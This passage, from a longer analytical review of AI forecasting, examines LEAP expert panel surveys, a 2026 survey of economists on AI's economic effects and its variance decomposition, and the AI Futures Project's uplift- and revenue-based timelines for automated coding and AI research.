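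Two experts can give nearly the same answer even if one thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the other does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if progress is slower. The expected share is 0.2 × 80% plus 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. Another expert gives rapid progress only a 5% chance, but expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. That expert's expected share is 23.5%. The share is sure to equal the probability only if the expert expects the whole panel to agree and to be right.

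Connacher Murphy, the white paper's first author, replied under Bouchard's post that there will be no objective measure of which scenario came true, so the Forecasting Research Institute needs the panel's later verdict to score forecasts and reward accuracy. He initially defended the use of probabilities, though he agreed that the text should say "best matching". By December 2, the institute had changed the wording, and the white paper now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

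Correcting the description doesn't fix the data. The scenarios run to several pages, and someone who had just read them could easily have answered the simpler question of how likely each one was. Those answers can't be separated from answers to the question as worded, so 23% is best treated as a rough sign that most experts don't expect rapid progress. The other findings from the first three waves don't depend on that figure.

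Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. The slow one includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, so a panelist who expects much less has no slower scenario to choose. Offering it as the lowest option might also make fast progress seem normal. Murphy answered that "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. He added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Bouchard is right that only a second version of the question, whose slowest scenario is slower, could show how much the framing matters.

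Uneven progress makes it even harder to choose a scenario. In the slow scenario, AI rarely produces new solutions to difficult problems, but this is no longer true in mathematics. In the moderate scenario, robots can find their way around any American home and load the dishwasher as fast as most people. In 2030, AI could be superhuman at mathematics while robots are still clumsy. Panelists would then have to decide which matters more, so two who agree about every ability could still choose different scenarios.

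Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also criticizes the institute's summaries. It argues that the short account of Wave 5 left out nuance from the full report on when AI would beat superforecasters. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, since the panel's superforecasters come from its list.

### Wave 8: dates for AGI and time horizons

In Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's members will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This question also depends on the panel's later opinion, but the answer is a probability because it concerns a single event.

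To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. It must also be commercially available, so the question covers deployment as well as capability, and a model that its developer keeps for internal use would not qualify.

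The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047. The institute's headline gives the 2050 date but omits the condition that agreement happens. Combining the 80% chance with the conditional dates puts the typical expert at about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s.

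The time-horizon questions were about the length of software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50% horizon. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the wave opened.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which the 80% horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

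On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, and the experts' median was only 10% higher than METR's figure.

The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but their median forecast is 2030. They may have expected progress to slow soon, or doubted that METR could measure such long tasks. The superforecasters' date of 2028 fits their forecast for 2026 much better.

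Panelists also considered which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's published highlights don't include the results. In earlier waves, panelists answered separate questions about the limits of AI and the obstacles to using it. They named seven cognitive limitations, such as shallow reasoning and the lack of long-term memory, and nine barriers to adoption, such as regulation, cost and the difficulty of redesigning workflows. In principle, the limitations explain slow progress in capability, and the barriers explain a long lag between capability and adoption. But the lists overlap. Hallucination is one of the limitations and also part of the barrier "lack of reliability", so a forecaster who attributes slow adoption to unreliable models is making a forecast about capability.

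### How far the panel moved

Wave 8 also repeated, for the first time, a question from the summer of 2025. Panelists assigned probabilities totaling 100% to six levels of AI's effect on society by 2040, using a scale from Nate Silver, a writer on forecasting. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

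The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times.

| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from level 7 to level 8. But of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Two surveys of different people would have shown a small overall rise but little of this individual movement.

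The clearest benefit of surveying the same people again is that a change in their forecasts can't come from a change in who answered. When the AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, part of the change could have come from having different respondents. The LEAP comparison rules that out, but only for the experts who stayed. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and those who left may have changed their minds differently.

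The repeated question is a poor measure of impact for two other reasons. The institute will never resolve it, because the levels are too subjective, so nobody can earn an accuracy prize on it. It also doesn't distinguish faster progress in capability from faster adoption, since an expert might have raised the forecast because models improved or because people were using them more than expected.

The institute would have to repeat a capability question and an impact question in the same wave to see whether the two forecasts move together. FrontierMath and work hours would have been a natural pair. An expert who raised the FrontierMath forecast from 75% to 95% but left work hours at 18% would not be expecting better mathematics to mean more use at work. Raising both forecasts would suggest that the expert sees the benchmark as a sign of useful ability. FrontierMath is now too close to its ceiling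 for this comparison, so a longer time horizon or the Remote Labor Index would be a better choice.

The superforecasters' capability and impact forecasts may have moved together. In the first three waves, they usually expected less progress than experts when the two groups differed. By Wave 8, they gave earlier dates than experts for both AGI and the eight-hour horizon, and their impact forecasts had risen almost twice as much as the experts' had. But there are no earlier answers to the same capability questions, so the apparent shift in capability forecasts could partly reflect a difference in the questions.

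The Mythos result was almost a natural experiment, because only forecasts submitted after May 8 could have taken it into account. But with three days left to respond, the late group was probably small, and people who answer at the last minute may differ from those who answer early. A short follow-up survey of the same panelists after a surprising release would give a cleaner comparison than the next repetition months later, when many other things will have changed.

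### Effects forecast under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9, in May and June 2026, linked capability and impact directly by having panelists forecast several effects twice, once assuming slow progress by 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. A separate 2026 survey of economists applies the same method to the wider economy.

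Cybercrime gives a more testable pair, because the FBI publishes annual figures for reported losses. These were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert forecast $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. About half of the increase forecast with rapid progress would also happen with slow progress. A large rise in losses would therefore be weak evidence of rapid progress, and a government planning for 2031 should expect losses to double in either scenario.

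The dispute over vote shares does not affect these forecasts, because panelists assumed each scenario when making them. It does matter for calculating a single expected loss, which requires a probability for each scenario. The 23% that experts gave for rapid progress can't be used as that scenario's probability, because it is an estimate of how the panel will vote. The calculation also requires a forecast for moderate progress, which the institute's summary does not give.

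## The 2026 survey of economists: economic forecasts conditional on capability

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) built the fullest paired design so far in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked each respondent how capable AI would be in 2030, what the US economy would look like in 2030 and 2050, and how their economic forecasts would change if AI turned out to be more or less capable. By contrast, mostly different people answered each question in the AI Impacts surveys and on Metaculus.

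The economists in the survey gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance and expected it to raise growth by about one percentage point. They disagreed far more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how likely it was to arrive by 2030. That finding is fairly well supported for these economists, but it is weaker evidence about the wider dispute between economists and people who expect AI to transform growth.

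### How the questions fit together

The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

Respondents first read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, nearly the same as LEAP's. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, AI agents can manage a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home. Respondents then gave the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel at the end of 2030. They were estimating the probability of an event, whereas LEAP's panelists estimated vote shares. Their answers still depend partly on how they expect the panel to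 judge.

As in LEAP, the scenarios describe AI's capabilities, not its adoption. Regulation, social norms or slow integration could still limit adoption. The scenarios also keep LEAP's conditions on cost and reliability, so a respondent who expects weak growth in the rapid scenario can't attribute it to AI being too expensive or unreliable.

Respondents then gave unconditional forecasts of more than a dozen economic measures for 2030 and 2050, taking into account everything they believed. They also forecast the same measures assuming each scenario had come true. For some measures, including growth, they also gave 10th and 90th percentile forecasts, but only for the unconditional case and the rapid scenario.

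Each expert gave both conditional and unconditional forecasts, so the team could check whether they were consistent. Someone who expects growth of 2% with slow progress and 3% with rapid progress can't sensibly give an unconditional forecast of 4%. The team invited experts with inconsistent answers to revise them, and left out unconditional forecasts that still fell outside the range of the conditional ones.

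The sample is small and selective. About 3% of the 4,866 experts the team contacted finished the survey. Only two of the economists who took part came from the list of well-known economists. Participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team weighted their answers by experience and region.

### What the economists expect

On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The table shows their median forecasts for 2050. Labor force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

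| Measure | Recent level | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth over five years | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Labor share of output | 55.5% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 40.0% | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% |

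The economy forecast under the rapid scenario differs from today's but is not unprecedented. American growth was higher than 3.5% in the decades after the Second World War, and labor force participation was below 60% in the 1960s, when fewer women had paid jobs. The richest tenth last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939.

The uncertainty around these medians is large. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the economists' 80% intervals for 2050 in the rapid scenario as 1.0% to 7.0% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for participation. The typical economist therefore sees a one-in-ten chance that growth around 2050 will be 1% or less, even if AI can outdo people at most tasks by 2030. The unconditional interval for growth is narrower, from 0.4% to 5.0%.

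Some accounts of the study give growth of about 4% in the rapid scenario. That figure comes from the abstract, where Karger and colleagues combine the forecasts of economists and AI experts. The AI experts' median forecasts alone were 5.3% for growth and 54% for participation.

Karger and colleagues also estimate that there would be about 10 million fewer jobs in 2050 with rapid progress than with slow progress. Forecast participation is 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. They multiply this difference by an adult population of about 270 million to get about 11 million, which they round down. The estimate excludes any effect AI has in the slow scenario, where economists still expect it to assist a quarter of work hours by 2050.

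The participation forecast is less robust than it appears. Without the weights, the economists' median for 2050 in the rapid scenario rises from 55% to 58% and the unconditional median rises from 58.3% to 60.0%, so the gap between them shrinks from 3.3 points to 2.0. The rapid-scenario median also combines two groups with different forecasts. About a quarter of the economists expected growth of at least 5% a year up to 2030 in that scenario, and their median for participation in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58% for the rest.

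For 2030, the economists expect AI to assist 8% of work hours if progress is slow and 24% if it is rapid, but they expect growth to be only 3.3% with rapid progress, compared with 2.0% with slow progress. Their doubts seem to be more about how much AI use will raise growth than about whether companies will use capable AI.

In their written explanations, the economists most often cited the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity. They also cited an aging population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. Some doubted that any rich country could sustain growth of 10% or more, because none has. One economist pointed out that GDP misses many uses of ChatGPT, and that AI could lower measured output where it makes a service such as medical diagnosis cheaper.

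### Why a small chance of rapid progress hardly shows

The economists thought moderate or rapid progress more likely than not, at 61%, yet their unconditional growth forecast is almost the same as recent growth. A weighted average shows why the two are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that growth would be 2.0% with slow progress, 2.5% with moderate progress and 3.5% with rapid progress. Expected growth is then:

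0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.5% + 0.14 × 3.5% ≈ 2.4%

If rapid progress raised growth no more than moderate progress does, the average growth forecast would be 2.3%. If instead the probability of rapid progress doubled to 28%, and the probabilities of the other two scenarios fell in proportion, the average would be only 2.6%. The average would change substantially only if rapid progress had a far larger effect on growth. For example, growth of 30% in the rapid scenario would bring the average to 6.2%.

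However, respondents gave medians, not averages, and a median changes even less. If a respondent gives rapid progress a 14% chance and is sure that growth would be higher in that scenario than in the others, their unconditional median is the 58th percentile of their forecast for growth without rapid progress, whether rapid progress would bring 5% growth or 30%. Readers therefore need the conditional forecasts, rather than the unconditional median of 2.5%, to judge whether economists reject the idea of explosive growth. In the rapid scenario, even the typical 90th percentile for 2050 is only 7%.

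Readers can also combine the conditional forecasts with their own view of AI progress. The economists answered before most of the advances of 2026, and a reader might now rule out slow progress and give rapid progress a 40% probability. With the illustrative growth rates, expected growth rises to 2.9%. A reader who accepts the economists' conditional forecasts would therefore not expect much more growth because of new AI capabilities alone. The economists on LEAP seem to reason this way. In February 2026, their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, twice as high as in this survey, but their median forecast for growth up to 2030 was also 2.5%.

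### Separating disagreement about pace from disagreement about effects

Forecasters can disagree about how fast AI will improve or how it will affect the economy, and each can also be unsure about both. Karger and colleagues separate these sources of variation with the law of total variance, which splits a quantity's variance into variance within groups and variance between them.

They first fit a probability distribution to each economist's percentiles and pool the results. Let Y be growth, and let I be an economist picked at random. R is 1 if progress is rapid and 0 if it is slow or moderate, which the analysis treats as a single scenario. The variance of growth has three parts:

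V(Y) = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + V(E[Y | R])

The first part is each economist's uncertainty about growth once the scenario is known. The second is how much the economists' expected growth rates differ within the same scenario, which is disagreement about effects. The third is how much average growth differs between scenarios.

This last part also has two components. Let D be the difference between average growth with and without rapid progress, and let p be an economist's probability of rapid progress. Then:

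V(E[Y | R]) = D² × (average of p(1 − p)) + D² × (variance of p)

The first component is large when individual economists are unsure which scenario will happen. The second is large when economists disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

An invented example in the study's appendix shows that the method can detect disagreement about pace. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it. A's forecast has four times the weight of B's in the pooled average for rapid progress, because A gives rapid progress four times the probability. The pooled averages are 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without, so the difference between them, D, is 5.36 points. The variance of p, the probability of rapid progress, is 0.15², or 0.0225, and multiplying it by D² gives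 0.65. The total variance is 6.05, so disagreement about pace accounts for 11% of it, and disagreement about effects accounts for 3%.

The economists' real forecasts look very different:

| Share of total variance | Invented example | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
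| Disagreement about effects | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Individual uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about pace | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For growth up to 2030, disagreement about AI's economic effects is about fifty times as large as disagreement about the pace of AI progress. However, most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. More than four-fifths of it would remain if every economist adopted the same average forecast for each scenario and the same probability of rapid progress.

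*Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted a summary that misread these shares. The summary attributed the 5.2% of variance between scenarios to disagreement about AI capabilities. Nearly all of that 5.2% is individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and only 0.3% is disagreement between them.

### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

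The economist Tom Cunningham had already reached the opposite view in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), which compares published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, such as 1.5% from Goldman Sachs. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how fast capabilities will improve, and less over AI's current impact, the speed of adoption, or how well AI services can replace human ones. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly attributes the disagreement to AI researchers expecting AGI when most economists do not.

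The two conclusions are about different people. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%. Among the surveyed economists, the middle half of forecasts for growth around 2050 in the rapid scenario ranged only from 3.0% to 4.5%. The survey includes too few extreme views to show why people at the extremes disagree.

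The formula for disagreement about pace supports the same conclusion. It multiplies the variance of p by D², so differences over the pace of AI matter little if rapid progress would change growth only slightly. The published shares imply that D is about one percentage point for growth up to 2030. All else equal, D would have to be about seven points for disagreement about pace to matter as much as disagreement about effects. Many of the people Cunningham has in mind expect at least that much, so the main question among them could easily be whether rapid progress will happen.

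Still, even the comparison between economists and AI experts provides some evidence against Cunningham. The two groups gave the scenarios almost the same probabilities, with AI experts giving rapid progress a 16% chance. Combining the economists' average probabilities with their median growth forecasts for 2050 gives growth of about 2.6%. Substituting the AI experts' probabilities leaves the result at 2.6%, but substituting their growth forecasts raises it to 3.6%. This calculation is rough because it treats medians as averages, but it suggests that almost all of the disagreement between the two groups is about growth within each scenario.

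Cunningham complicates his own argument in an April 2026 draft, *Taking AGI Literally*, where he admits that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks things "would go bananas" if they could. If an economist who specializes in AI needed that long to take the assumption seriously, some respondents may not have done so while forecasting more than a dozen measures in a survey. In that case, they might have based their forecasts for the rapid scenario on less capable AI than it described.

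### How far to trust the conditional forecasts

Two respondents can choose the same scenario and still imagine different AI. If one pictures progress just beyond the moderate scenario and another pictures something much more powerful, the analysis counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that it weakens the contrast with Cunningham. They reply that the written explanations are fairly consistent, with respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

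Combining the slow and moderate scenarios causes a similar problem, because economists confident of slow progress disagree about pace with those confident of moderate progress. This problem is too small to overturn the result. The median growth forecasts up to 2030 are 2.0% for the slow scenario and 2.6% for the moderate one. Disagreement would be greatest if half the economists were certain of slow progress and half of moderate progress. The 0.6-point gap would then produce a variance of 0.09, or 4% of the total, far below the 16% for effects.

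The economists gave no 10th and 90th percentiles for slow or moderate progress, so the team calculated that spread from the unconditional and rapid forecasts. For some economists, at most about a fifth on any question, the calculation produced a negative variance, which is impossible, and the team left them out of this analysis. This tends to happen when someone gives rapid progress a substantial chance and expects it to have a large effect, but gives a narrow unconditional range. The exclusions may therefore have removed some of the economists whose forecasts depend most on the pace of AI progress, though it is hard to tell how much this affects the results.

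Anchoring could also have made the forecasts too cautious. The survey displayed a chart of past values next to each economic question, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have stayed too close to it. The scenario question also included an anchor, an earlier expert panel's expectation that 48% of its members would choose moderate progress. The economists' average probability for that scenario was 47%. The follow-up messages may have added some pressure too, since the team also queried growth forecasts above 30% and answers that most other respondents disagreed with. But revisions and exclusions together lowered the economists' forecast for growth up to 2030 in the rapid scenario only from 3.5% to 3.3%.

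If the charts anchored respondents and pulled their forecasts for every scenario toward the same historical average, they also reduced D and made disagreement about pace seem less important. The team could test this by hiding the charts from a random half of respondents.

Some economic models produce far more growth than even the AI experts forecast. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, note that some researchers consider growth above 30% a year plausible. In their model, AI accelerates growth more easily than they had expected. In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model an extreme scenario in which US growth reaches 15% a year by 2030.

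Mild scenarios may explain part of the difference, since Karger and colleagues grant that their sample and scenarios may not capture the most extreme beliefs about AI. But the survey's rapid scenario already includes robots that can do the full range of factory work and AI researchers that finish years of work in days, so adoption probably explains more. In the extreme scenario of Jones and colleagues, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The survey's rapid scenario assumes only that AI could do such work, and the economists expect it to assist with about a quarter of work hours by then. Assisting a worker for an hour is also much less than doing the hour's work. The survey and the model are therefore about different questions, so a high growth figure from the model does not show that the economists have misjudged what capable AI would do.

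The dates are the most serious weakness. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first economic forecasts stop almost a year earlier. They cover growth over the five years up to the beginning of 2030 and participation at the beginning of that year. Low growth up to 2030 in the rapid scenario may therefore mean only that the most capable systems arrived too late to affect the figures.

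The 2050 forecasts leave plenty of time for effects, but they don't specify how AI develops after 2030. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 whatever happened by 2030. Another expected progress to level off at some point, and doubted that systems based on language models could ever get that far without a new approach. If these two give different growth forecasts for 2050 in the slow scenario, they may be disagreeing about AI's later progress, but the analysis counts the difference as disagreement about the economy. This may help explain why disagreement about effects on participation rises from 12% of the variance in 2030 to 40% in 2050. It could also account for part of the difference between economists and AI experts.

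A forecast for 2035 would be a better test, because the economy would have had about four years to respond to the AI of 2030 and later progress would have had less time to obscure the comparison. For the 2050 forecast, respondents could also estimate the chance, under each scenario, that AI reaches the rapid level by 2045. If two economists gave the same estimate but still disagreed about growth, their disagreement would be much more likely to be about the economy itself.

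## Forecasts of automated AI research that use revenue and uplift as evidence of capability

Karger and colleagues fixed the level of capability and had economists forecast its effects. The AI Futures Project does the reverse, using how much AI speeds up programmers and how much AI companies earn to estimate when AI will be able to take over programming at a leading lab. These economic measures add evidence about a capability that no benchmark measures well. But the forecast can't show how long economic effects take to follow a capability, because the method already assumes the length of that delay.

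The capability is Automated Coder, defined as AI so useful for coding that a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No lab is likely to face that choice, so people may disagree about when Automated Coder arrived, even after it has.

### Why time horizon alone was weak

Until August 2026, the project's model used METR's time horizon to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive. The model projects effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. If a lab doubles its training compute and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute quadruples. A forecaster chose the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model used the past relation between time horizons and effective compute to estimate when AI would reach it.

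Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. If horizons double every four months, raising the requirement from one month of human work to three years adds about five doublings and delays the date by 21 months. Forecasters also disagree about how much the growth of horizons will speed up, which can also change the date substantially.

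The August revision therefore added uplift and revenue. Each of the three authors weights each method, or anchor, and the model combines the results using those weights. Uplift gets the most weight. Time horizon is easier to measure, but the authors have a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would bring than of what horizon it would have.

### The uplift rule

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to how fast people work. Lifland and his co-authors assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

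uplift after *t* months − 1 = (uplift now − 1) × 2^(*t* / doubling time)

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20x for Automated Coder. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, that is about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

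Changing one input at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |

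The alternative inputs all come from evidence that the paper cites. The 32x is the full model's median requirement. The 1.04x and 1.2x are the ends of the range from a METR study, and METR thinks the study underestimated uplift because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The 4x comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The least certain input is therefore today's uplift, which could in principle be measured now. Varying it moves the date by more than two and a half years.

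The doubling time is also based on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The amount above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. The authors raise this estimate to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

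They accept that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but reply that the doubling time is still right unless the exaggeration has been growing. This is correct if staff overstate the amount above 1 by the same factor every time. However, the two surveys differ, since the 1.25x is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4x is a geometric mean. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

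Uplift also differs conceptually from Automated Coder, because it describes people working with AI rather than AI working alone. A reader of the August post objected that any speed-up multiplied by zero programmers is zero. The full model addresses this by treating programming as a range of tasks of varying difficulty, and Automated Coder arrives once AI can do all of them. Rising uplift then indicates how quickly the remaining human tasks are disappearing.

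That inference fails if a few tasks still need people. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review all the code. Programmers in that position could truthfully report a large uplift in writing code even though their employer still needed them.

### The revenue rule

For the revenue anchor, the AI Futures Project fits a curve relating the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points:

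revenue = revenue now × 10^(rise in ECI / 15)

A rise of five ECI points therefore goes with about 2.2 times the revenue. To get a date, the forecaster guesses how much the leading developer would be earning when it first built an Automated Coder, uses the curve to find the matching ECI score, and checks when the model predicts that score will be reached. Tying revenue to ECI rather than to time lets the model account for a slowdown in data-center construction, or for AI research that speeds itself up.

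The authors acknowledge that the curve omits the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers and its profit margin on that service, both of which affect revenue. A lab can sell more of the same model by moving chips from research to customers, and it may earn more from that model by raising prices. Even with those factors held constant, revenue might not be an exponential function of ECI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds that fierce competition from open-source models most likely keeps prices below the value customers get, in which case revenue understates capability.

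The authors use their judgment to adjust for these problems. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expected a slowdown and assumed current growth of five to seven times a year. They had reason to be cautious, since forecasters in the AI Digest survey had badly misjudged revenue a year earlier, though by underestimating it.

### Three anchors, one forecaster

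Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors gave him "basically the same answer, independently", and this made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied. This gives some protection against choosing inputs to fit a conclusion, but it doesn't make the answers independent.

Each anchor requires a guess at the time horizon, uplift or revenue that corresponds to Automated Coder. Kokotajlo supplied all three guesses, presumably using the same picture of an Automated Coder. If he imagines it as closer to today's systems than it is, all three guesses will be too low and all three dates too early. The anchors also share a projection of effective compute, so an error in that projection moves every date in the same direction. The data are correlated too, because better coding models lengthen time horizons, speed up programmers and bring in customers.

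The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. Eli Lifland, however, saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

Kokotajlo also cites a fourth method, which compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario. The AI Futures Project estimated in July that progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, Automated Coder arrives 1.75 years after publication, so at 75% of that pace it would take 2.33 years and arrive in mid-2027. This method is not independent either, because the AI Futures Project also wrote the scenario and the comparison includes revenue. Revenue growth therefore counts as evidence twice.

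The three authors' overall forecasts from August differ much more than Kokotajlo's three anchors do:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They used the same model and much the same evidence, but Kokotajlo's median is more than two years earlier than Lifland's, partly because Lifland adds time for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. The date seems to depend more on who sets the inputs than on which anchor they use. A better test of whether the anchors agree would have different people set the inputs for each one, without seeing one another's choices.

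### The November update

New evidence made these forecasts out of date less than three months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work with access to Anthropic's staff and internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

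The estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the previous pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

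From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The forecasters switched to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

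| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only the model's runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

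The February date is the least trustworthy. The authors obtained it by running the August model many times and discarding every run that didn't match METR's finding. That finding was in the top 4% of the model's predictions, which could mean that the few matching runs are right or that the model is wrong. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2x speed-up in May, they got a later date.

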